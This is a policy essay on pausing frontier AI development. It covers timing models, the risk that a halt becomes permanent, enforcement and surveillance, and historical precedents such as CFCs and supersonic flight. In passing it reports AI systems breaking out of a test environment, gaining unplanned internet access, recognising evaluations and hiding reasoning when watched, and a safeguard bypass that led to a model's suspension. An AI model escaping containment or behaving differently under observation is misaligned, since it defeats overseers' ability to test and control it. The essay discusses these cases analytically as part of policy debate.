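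The choice is different if people can wait while research makes AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Let *r* be the continuous rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). His formula gives these waiting times:

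| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which people should launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of its current level | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 20% of its current level | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 90% of its current level | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little if research makes little progress, and if progress is very fast, people soon have most of the benefit. The longest waits come when progress is moderate and the risk starts high and falls steadily.

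The model overstates the harm of short delays. It uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so they would still receive the benefits after a delay of a few years. If the rate stayed at 0.75 per cent, the wait of 3.2 years in the table would become 8.6 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate rises as people age.

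Bostrom's more detailed models include risk aversion and people caring less about the distant future, which often lengthen the wait. They also include a better quality of life after superintelligence, which tends to shorten it. The speed of safety research varies over time in these models. Before anyone can build superintelligence, researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once a system is ready, they can examine it, test it and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks to months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that.

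This is why he often favours moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing for a few months or years before launching it. In some of his scenarios, developers should speed up the early work to reach the productive stage sooner. Gan's model partly supports him. If stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is about nine months into the 18-month period. But waiting until then reduces the final risk only from 30 to 27 per cent. If early knowledge keeps its value, the best time is at the start.

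A late pause helps only if developers can study the finished system without losing control of it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, which is a reason not to take that control for granted. A developer also needs a long enough lead over its competitors to pause, and Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it could drive research into secret programmes, or come so early that people will not agree to a second one. He does not recommend a particular policy.

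In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the calculation for ignoring future generations and for mostly measuring well-being instead of asking what people want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss.

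The point about future generations is decisive for anyone who cares about them. Bostrom cites his earlier finding that, if future people count, even a very long delay that makes extinction less likely can be worthwhile. He leaves that perspective for later work, so his waiting times are only a partial answer. Häggström's claim about what people would accept is a plausible guess. Consent is harder to apply than he suggests, because a halt would also affect people who had not agreed to it, including patients who might have lived longer with AI's help.

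### What researchers could learn during a pause

The speed of learning is an assumption in each of these models. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that researchers would learn very little during a pause, because alignment researchers need to try ideas on a real system and correct what goes wrong. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had no such system to study and relied mostly on theory. Belrose thought this theoretical work had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas. A pause would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose considered well aligned already.

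Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but calls the models of 2026 an almost endless "gold mine" of insight. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time to run AI companies more carefully, improve alignment and testing, and study what happens inside models.

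Belrose and Amodei agree that alignment research needs capable models, and such models now exist. Researchers could keep studying them during a halt to training, so Belrose's history of the years before GPT-3 is a weak argument against a halt today. Researchers can also study the Hugging Face attack, a failure that GPT-4 was too weak to produce.

Part of Belrose's objection still holds. Researchers would eventually run out of new things to learn from the same models, and they could not test whether their methods work on stronger ones. Good behaviour in GPT-4 did not prevent later models from misbehaving. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

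People who want to slow down also disagree about how long the research would take. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. He does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

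Gan's model shows how much depends on the answer. The table gives the risk of catastrophe after a pause at the start of the 18-month period, if safety research gets its usual share of compute, compute does not grow during the pause, and the risk without a pause is 75 per cent:

| Productivity of safety research | One-year pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 40% | 18% |
| Half the fitted value | 57% | 41% |
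| None | 76% | 76% |

At the fitted value, a pause of a year or two greatly reduces the risk, as Amodei expects, but does not make it very small, as Lifland's standard requires. At half that value, a two-year pause achieves about as much as a one-year pause does at the fitted value. If research achieves nothing, the pause slightly increases the risk, because people spend longer with the first model.

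Anthropic's proposed waiting periods may add up to less than a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the company's 14-day trial inadequate. If six more generations of models follow once AI begins to improve itself, as Häggström supposes, waiting 14 days after each would add at most 84 days. Waiting the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would add 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of his "year or two".

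These estimates of how fast safety research works are opinions, including those from people who build the models. Gan writes that nobody has measured how productive the research is at reducing the hazard. Researchers could measure part of this without waiting for a pause, by developing a safety method on an older model and checking how much misbehaviour it still prevents in a newer one. If most methods kept working, that would support pausing early, because the knowledge would last. If most stopped working, that would support Bostrom's late pause, provided developers could control the stronger system while studying it.

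## Whether a halt could be undone

What researchers learn during a halt is useful only if someone acts on it. The argument from reversibility and the worked example both assume that society would lift a halt once it learned that development was safe. But the halt might become permanent, investors might lose interest in AI, or the agencies that enforced the halt might keep their powers. AI might also advance dangerously fast once the halt ended.

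### How reliable a halt would have to be

In the example, waiting is worth 81 and going ahead is worth 50. Suppose there is a chance *p* that the government never lifts the halt, even after learning that the technology is benign, in which case society gains nothing. Waiting is then worth 81 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 50 when *p* is above 31/81, or about 38 per cent. A government could therefore have good reason to wait even if it thought the halt had a one in three chance of never ending.

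A larger catastrophe raises this threshold, because it makes going ahead less attractive and leaves the value of waiting unchanged. With a 10 per cent chance of harm, the thresholds are:

| Damage if the technology is harmful | Value of going ahead | Waiting is better if the chance of a permanent halt is below |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 14% |
| 400 | 50 | 38% |
| 600 | 30 | 63% |
| 800 | 10 | 88% |

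Once the damage exceeds 900, even a ban that is certain to be permanent is better than going ahead. People who think AI could kill everyone therefore have less reason to fear a permanent halt than people who expect a smaller disaster with the same probability.

These thresholds hold only if the government is certain to learn the truth by waiting. If it has only an even chance of doing so, waiting is worth 63 and the threshold for damage of 400 falls from 38 to 21 per cent. The thresholds also rest on the assumption that a permanent halt does society no harm beyond the lost benefits, which the blogger Scott Alexander disputes in *Pause For Thought*, his review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that a world without AI had a more than even chance of ruin or severe decline within a century, most likely because of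 synthetic biology. If a permanent halt were worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold would be 24 per cent.

### Pauses that become permanent

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who raised the industrial-revolution objection, estimated the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no fixed, predictable end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a world of minimal regulation. Governments might impose one by banning AI development outright, repeatedly extending a temporary pause, or regulating so strictly that nobody can build AI.

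His estimate is not directly comparable with the 38 per cent threshold. It includes long delays that eventually end. If each period in the example is a year and the halt lasts ten years, waiting is still worth about 31, so a government could accept a 62 per cent chance of such a delay. The estimate also includes bans that rightly stay in place because AI is dangerous. However, it is the chance that governments impose a lasting restriction at all, so the chance that a halt lasts too long once imposed could be higher.

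Barnett expected governments to extend a pause by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law required proof, developers might be unable to provide it for decades. People who mainly feared for their jobs could also campaign to keep the pause.

Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could turn into a "de facto permaban". He compares those deciding when to launch superintelligence to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but, each time the moment comes, prefers to wait a little longer. Repeated delay is possible even if everyone's preferences are consistent over time. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, so waiting for decades may suit them, and their successors will be in the same position. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless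 a single dominant country or an international body controlled the timing.

He considers a pause by the leading company the least likely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a mass movement against AI rather than officials' technical judgement. An international ban is the most likely to last, because it would stop development everywhere. Supporters of a halt therefore face a trade-off, because strict worldwide enforcement gives the most protection but removes the competition that would push governments to end the halt.

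In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) replies that a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it and can repeal the ban. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, likewise doubted that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was pointless.

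Companies and armed forces would also press for an end to the halt. Barnett himself argued that an international ban would be hard to sustain because a country that broke it could become enormously rich. But the pressure for repeal could still be weak relative to the possible benefits, because patients do not campaign for treatments that nobody has invented, while workers who fear losing their jobs know what they could lose. Alexander thought most people in 1923 would not have believed that California could effectively ban building houses.

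A further reply is that humanity can recover from a long delay but not from extinction. This is true of humanity as a whole, but the people who die during the delay cannot recover what they lose. In Bostrom's calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, so many of them would die before a 40-year halt ended, and their loss would be permanent. Someone who also counts future generations will regard the same halt as a temporary loss.

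### Investment that does not return

Even if governments lifted a halt, development might not recover. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on rising investment and on Moore's law, which steadily makes computing cheaper. Because investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, and leave progress dependent on Moore's law alone. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and so wants to go ahead now.

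This would be a serious delay but not a permanent one. Matthew Barnett wrote that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If it keeps halving every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in ten years. Far fewer investors would then have to return to fund it, although a halt to chip production could slow the fall in prices.

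AI companies would also keep their customers if the halt applied only to training. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, thinks today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. If so, the companies would have money to invest when the halt ended.

A commenter on *financial costs of an ai pause*, a post about a two-year pause enforced by an international agency, expects money that leaves AI to move to the next-best industry. Investors could move it back if AI offered better returns again. Skilled teams may be harder to rebuild. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a pausing company should move its staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. A fixed end date would also help, because investors and engineers could plan for it. A long halt with no clear end is therefore the most likely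 to cause a lasting loss of momentum.

### The surveillance objection

Max Hodak objects that enforcing a ban on training would take an "exhaustive surveillance state". His objection concerns reversibility as well as freedom, because a government that built such a system might keep it after the halt ended. Bostrom also fears that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction.

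How much governments would have to monitor depends on what they ban. *The Closing Window* describes a regime in which governments would ban training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips to make sure they went there. They would also restrict research that undermined the threshold, such as work on spreading a training run over many sites.

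Restrictions on research could affect people's privacy far more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers scanning requests and answers, and inspectors could also review the data that companies use for training. A government with this access could look for political opponents as easily as for banned research.

Matthew Barnett expected the surveillance needed to enforce a halt to increase over time, because cheaper chips and better methods would let smaller groups train dangerous models. He thought that training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. To stop better methods from spreading, governments would have to police what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause probably couldn't last more than a few decades without a global police state.

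Manheim replied that no treaty had yet led to global tyranny. Alexander considered the fear silly, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't comply. He expected people to turn against a ban once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers. If he is right, freedom is safer than Hodak fears, but a long halt would collapse and the danger from AI would return. Hodak's objection is strongest against a halt that has to last for decades. A halt of a few years could rely mainly on inspecting data centres, though it might still need some limits on research.

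### A sudden jump after the pause

The overhang from a halt could include better methods as well as chips. Alexander explains that gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before building much stronger ones.

Gan's model can illustrate how large the jump might be. It assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and that quadrupling the compute for research doubles the speed of progress. The table applies his formulas to a pause at the start of the 18-month period of rapid development:

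| Length of pause | Compute when it ends | Time needed for the 18 months of progress | Share of compute that keeps the original pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1× | 18 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 4× | 11 months | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months | 3% |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 1 month | 0.05% |

A government could prevent the jump by limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The last column shows how strict the limit would have to be. After a five-year pause, a company that was allowed to use 0.05 per cent but secretly used 1 per cent would progress more than four times as fast as intended. Inspectors could easily miss such a small share.

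Compute is unlikely to grow a thousandfold during a halt, because companies would have less reason to buy chips. The hardwired pause would stop the production of training chips for about ten years, its authors told Nautilus. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* estimates that an AI chip has a useful life of one to three years, based partly on a statement by an unnamed Google architect about heavily used chips. Even if chips lasted twice as long with lighter use, few of today's would still work after ten years. Development would then resume slowly, and governments could control its speed by limiting production of new training chips.

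Better methods would remain a problem. Matthew Barnett also pointed out that governments could be afraid to lift a pause because a jump might follow. They might then extend the pause while the potential jump kept growing.

### Conditions for lifting a halt

All four dangers depend partly on what would end the halt. The post *Doing something once is in general extremely helpful* supports pausing as soon as possible, but one reader thought a pause would be a "complete non-starter" without stated conditions for lifting or extending it.

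The simplest condition for ending a halt is a fixed date. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. If a treaty sets an end date, the pause lapses unless governments agree to extend it, which makes a permanent ban less likely. But nobody can know in advance whether five years will be enough to make AI safe.

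The Statement on Superintelligence instead requires "broad scientific consensus" on safety. If that means near-unanimity, a small minority of scientists could keep the ban in place. Scientists may also lack the evidence to agree. Rodriguez reports that Astra, an OpenAI model, recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. A model that behaves well only because it notices a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested. Bostrom thinks that, in theory, a rule allowing development once a system meets safety standards could be better than a ban, but that governments might struggle to write sensible standards precisely enough.

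The Statement's other condition is "strong public buy-in". Nora Belrose feared in 2023 that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture war almost unconnected to the state of safety research. Some campaigners object to the aim of AI development as well as its dangers. *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, an essay from August 2026, rejects a "pause button" as inadequate and calls for an end to the industry's attempt to make people obsolete. No safety test would satisfy someone who holds that view. If well-informed voters shared it, they could legitimately keep the ban, and their choice would not show that society was unable to lift it.

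Someone must also judge whether developers have met the conditions. This issue arose on a small scale in June 2026, when the US government suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), officials pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. An executive order from the week before had not specified who could halt a model's deployment. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a clear and transparent process set out in law.

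The administration said the model could return once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. In *AI #173*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called such a fix impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code can also help attackers. He put the chance of the suspension ending by 1 July at slightly less than half. It ended completely on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier, a filter that detects and blocks certain requests. Officials evidently did not insist on the complete fix he considered impossible. But the suspension stopped the use of one finished model that customers wanted back, and fewer people would demand an end to a ban on models that nobody has built.

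Countries that agreed to an international halt would also have to decide who may end it. One country could prolong the halt for the rest if ending it required unanimous agreement, but if any country can leave when it likes, the halt may last only as long as the least patient member wants. Belrose expected intense conflict over this, possibly including violence.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026 and resumed both times. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

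These pauses show that a developer can stop important work and restart it within weeks. They are poor evidence about a longer halt, because investors and staff had little time to leave. They also do not show that a company will wait for proof of safety. Rodriguez writes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Testers later told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

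A treaty would be much harder to arrange than a pause by one company. Irving points out that a company can define a pause to suit its own teams and can resume training if others do not follow. OpenAI did not need a rival's consent to start or stop, and no foreign government had to check that it was complying. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints their appeal to the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

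A treaty could also collapse before anyone decided to lift the halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, each of which could gain by secretly continuing development. Both comply as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But if compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can catch up faster, so the other has less time to respond.

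In his example, at the start of the pause the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up, but two years later it would need only 5.7 months. The agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, it lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible. Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months.

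These figures depend on payoffs Gan assumed for each country, so they are not forecasts. They show that a badly designed treaty may end too soon as well as too late. A ban on making new training chips would help with both the early collapse and the later jump, because both result from compute growing during the pause.

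## What happened when other technologies were halted or restricted

Governments and scientists have stopped work on other technologies for periods ranging from months to half a century. If societies have given up deeply entrenched technologies, commitment alone does not make stopping impossible. A permanent halt is also less of a concern if halts usually end once the reason for them has gone. The five cases below range from a laboratory technique about a year old to a chemical industry more than fifty years old.

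### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser recount what followed in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Paul Berg of Stanford and other molecular biologists worried that the experiments might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or give harmless microbes genes that cause cancer. Scientists could do the work with benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories, so a leak could reach people living nearby. In July 1974 Berg's group published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks, and most complied.

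In February 1975, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, almost all of them life scientists, proposed a way to resume paused recombinant DNA experiments. Laboratories would match their containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and would not do the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, based its official guidelines on these proposals in June 1976. A laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grants, but private companies did not have to follow them.

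Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that much of the work of setting rules came after Asilomar and involved the public, so they reject the common claim that Asilomar proves scientists can govern themselves. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the experiments planned at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, knowing that the city might ban the research if it could not agree on rules. The ordinance that Cambridge passed in February 1977 went further than the federal guidelines, after residents called for a biohazards committee and regular inspections.

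Cambridge soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser partly credit the trust that the hearings built, though a city with Harvard and MIT might have attracted the industry anyway. The accidents that Berg's group feared did not happen, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s.

### Gain-of-function research on viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in nature. Critics feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

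In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had a policy for judging such work. The NIH told 21 projects to stop and later exempted 10 of them. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing each project.

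In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the United States and ended such funding in countries such as China. His order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the government took more than 14 months. The policy, dated 20 July 2026, turned the suspension into a standing ban. The government will not fund research that aims at, or runs a substantial risk of, certain dangerous results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026).

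Earlier US rules on gain-of-function research relied mainly on a list of pathogens, while the new ones can apply to any biological agent. Borderline projects can still receive funding after a review that includes an independent body. Institutions must check all their life-science research, and those that break the rules may lose federal funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the case-by-case reviews because no list could anticipate everything biologists might try.

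### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in the 1930s and later in spray cans, foam and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, since other propellants were cheap, but kept using CFCs for cooling. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had settled what was causing the thinning.

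The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992 as evidence of harm grew and better substitutes became available. Industrial countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

American industry had estimated that equipment worth about $135 billion depended on CFCs in the United States alone. The Montreal Protocol limited the production and trade of the chemicals but let owners keep using this equipment. A halt to AI training could similarly prevent the development of new models while letting people keep using existing ones.

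Regulation helped bring about the substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The absence of a substitute at the start of a debate is therefore weak evidence that none is possible, because companies may see no reason to develop one until they expect a ban. Some of the first replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down.

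Countries report their production and trade each year, and the treaty forbids members to trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. A fund has given developing countries more than $4 billion to help them phase out the chemicals. Scientists can also check compliance from a distance by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. There is no equally simple way to detect a secret AI training run from a distance.

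### Nuclear power in Germany

In 2000, a German government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to close each nuclear reactor after about 32 years of operation. In 2010, when the country's 17 reactors produced more than a fifth of its electricity, Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by 12 years on average. The following March, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel suspended Germany's oldest reactors within days, and by summer, parliament had voted to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis, the government let the last three run until April 2023.

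Germany replaced the lost electricity with coal, gas, imports and a growing supply of renewable power. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies €2.43 billion in compensation. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures after Fukushima had cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and their pollution killed people. They thought this far exceeded the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste. Supporters of the exit would give more weight to the risk of a disaster like Chernobyl and to waste that stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

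Germany's parliament could still repeal the law that phased out nuclear power, but the operating companies have been dismantling the reactors. In October 2025 demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at the Gundremmingen plant in Bavaria. The phase-out was easy to reverse in 2010, when most of the reactors were still running, and it has become harder to reverse with each reactor that workers dismantle.

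### Supersonic flight over land

The US government committed to developing a supersonic airliner in 1963. Britain and France were already planning Concorde, and American officials feared losing sales and prestige. According to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the programme, President Kennedy told Congress that three dangers might justify changing or ending it: the engineers might not solve the technical problems, the aircraft might not be profitable, or its sonic booms might disturb people too much.

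An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people hear as a sonic boom in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months to find out whether residents would get used to them. The share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 per cent, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*.

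By 1969 all three of Kennedy's dangers had become real. The planned aircraft had more than doubled in weight, its booms would be louder than thunder at close range, and it was unlikely to compete with ordinary jets. A government panel also found that the feared foreign competition was not appearing, because Concorde had serious problems too. Outside experts advised President Nixon to end the programme, but he continued it, saying, as Kennedy had, that he wanted America to lead the world in air transport. The people who had to apply Kennedy's conditions also wanted the aircraft, so the conditions did not stop the project.

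Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, after nearly $1 billion of spending. The physicist William Shurcliff had campaigned against it since 1967, writing letters and press releases in the evenings for a league that grew to about 4,000 members. The historian David Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, argues that the sonic booms made the opponents' victory possible because they were so frightening and hard to ignore.

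In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, except on specially authorised test flights. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency objected only to sonic booms reaching the ground. It banned supersonic speed because nobody could yet control booms reliably or say how strong a boom people should have to accept. It also noted that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it allowed test flights partly so that somebody could show this.

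Engineers have now flown supersonic aircraft without the sonic boom reaching the ground. At the right altitude and speed, and in suitable weather, the atmosphere bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the surface. NASA measured the effect in flight tests, and the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025. That June, Trump gave the FAA 180 days, until 3 December, to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land (Federal Register, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, 2025). The agency did not publish its proposal until July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026).

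The new rule would allow supersonic flight if the pressure of any boom on the ground did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twelfth of the average in Oklahoma City. Airliners would also need a second rule, on noise at take-off and landing. The FAA aims to complete both by mid-2027, according to its *Supersonic Flight*. The 1973 ban remains in force until the first rule takes effect.

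### The cases side by side

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | CFCs | German nuclear power | Supersonic flight over the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment beforehand | Small: a new technique in a few laboratories | 21 projects in 2014 | About $135 billion of equipment in the US | 17 reactors, over a fifth of electricity | Nearly $1 billion, but no airliner in service |
| Who decided | Scientists, then the NIH and some cities | The White House | Governments, by treaty | Parliament | Congress ended the airliner; the FAA banned the flights |
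| Substitute | Safer versions of the experiments | Safer experiments, for some questions | Yes, developed partly because of the rules | Coal, gas, imports, renewables | Ordinary jets |
| How others checked compliance | Colleagues, grant conditions, local inspections | Grant conditions and institutional reviews | Reports, trade rules, air measurements | Regulators; a running reactor is hard to hide | Air traffic control; people hear the booms |
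| Duration | About two years | 38 months from 2014; from May 2025, now a standing ban | Permanent; complete in rich countries since 1996 | Complete since April 2023, with no end date | 53 years so far |
| Cost of keeping or reversing it | Short delay; easy to reverse | Lost or delayed research; easy to reverse in 2017 | Over $4 billion in aid, plus industry's costs; little demand for reversal | €3–8 billion a year by one estimate; reversal means rebuilding | Unknown loss of faster travel; reversal needs new rules and aircraft |

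### Early pauses and late exits

The two pauses in biology caused little disruption because little depended on the work. A few laboratories did other experiments, kept their staff and equipment, and resumed when the rules allowed. But the scientists who paused in 1974 did not know whether the danger was real, which is the usual drawback of acting early. Governments had much more evidence of danger when they acted on CFCs and nuclear power, but phasing them out was slow and expensive.

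Germany closed all its nuclear reactors, even though the light-water design that Cowan studied had beaten its rivals there as elsewhere. Countries also phased out CFCs, which had been part of daily life almost everywhere. These cases count strongly against the idea that people cannot abandon a technology once they have built an economy around it. In both, governments spread the change over many years so that owners could get more use out of their equipment, and they compensated some of those who lost money. Consumers also still had refrigeration and electricity.

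AI resembles different cases in different respects. Far more money has been invested in it than in any of the five. But a halt to training would stop models that nobody uses yet, as Congress stopped an airliner before it had carried any passengers, despite the money already spent on it. Existing models could serve most users in the meantime, as ordinary jets went on serving passengers. Investors who had paid for data centres in the hope of much better models would find the existing ones a poor substitute.

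The airliner is also the only one of the five technologies whose supporters relied heavily on the argument that there was a race with foreign rivals. Britain and France carried on, and Concorde entered service in 1976, but only two airlines, both state-owned at the time, ever flew it. The United States lost little by dropping out because there was little to win. Nixon had received advice about how much winning would be worth, but he set it aside. The example won't reassure anyone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, but it is a reason to check how much winning is worth before racing.

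### Why some halts ended and others stayed

The halts of 1974 and 2014 ended in similar ways. In each case, someone was assigned to write rules for resuming the work, and an organised group of scientists wanted to resume it. For most of the time it was in force, the ban on supersonic flight had neither a rule-writer nor an organised group seeking its end. The FAA set no date for reviewing it, and after 1971 the United States had no supersonic airliner whose maker would press for change. CFC bans have lasted for a better reason. The chemicals would still destroy ozone, and the companies that once sold them now sell something else.

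Restarting usually took longer than planned. The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, and the 120-day deadline set in 2025 stretched to 14 months, followed by a ban on part of the field. Trump gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the supersonic ban, and the agency took almost 13 months just to propose a replacement. Stopping can be much quicker, as when Germany suspended its oldest reactors within days of Fukushima. The delays in restarting suggest that a six-month pause in AI training would last longer than planned, particularly if officials had not written the rules for resuming before it began.

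A delay of this kind is different from a ban that never ends. Even the 53-year ban gives only limited support to the fear of a permanent ban. It may have outlasted its original reason by some years, but that reason held for most of the period. Sonic booms were as unpleasant in 1990 as in 1973, and engineers had not shown that an airliner could avoid them. NASA is still studying how people react to quieter booms.

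Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recommends regulating a technology's effects rather than the technology itself, as governments did when they controlled railway fares and workers' safety instead of tracks and switches. The FAA's new approach is consistent with this advice, since it is replacing the ban, which limits speed, with a limit on noise. It could not have done this in 1973, because a limit on an effect works only if officials can measure the effect and know how much of it is acceptable.

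AI regulators are closer to the FAA's position in 1973. They can count the operations used in training, but they have no reliable measure of whether a model would escape control, partly because some models recognise when researchers are testing them. A ban above a compute threshold is therefore crude, like a speed limit. The supersonic case suggests allowing controlled experiments during the ban so that researchers can find a better measure.

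### How historians and analysts use such cases

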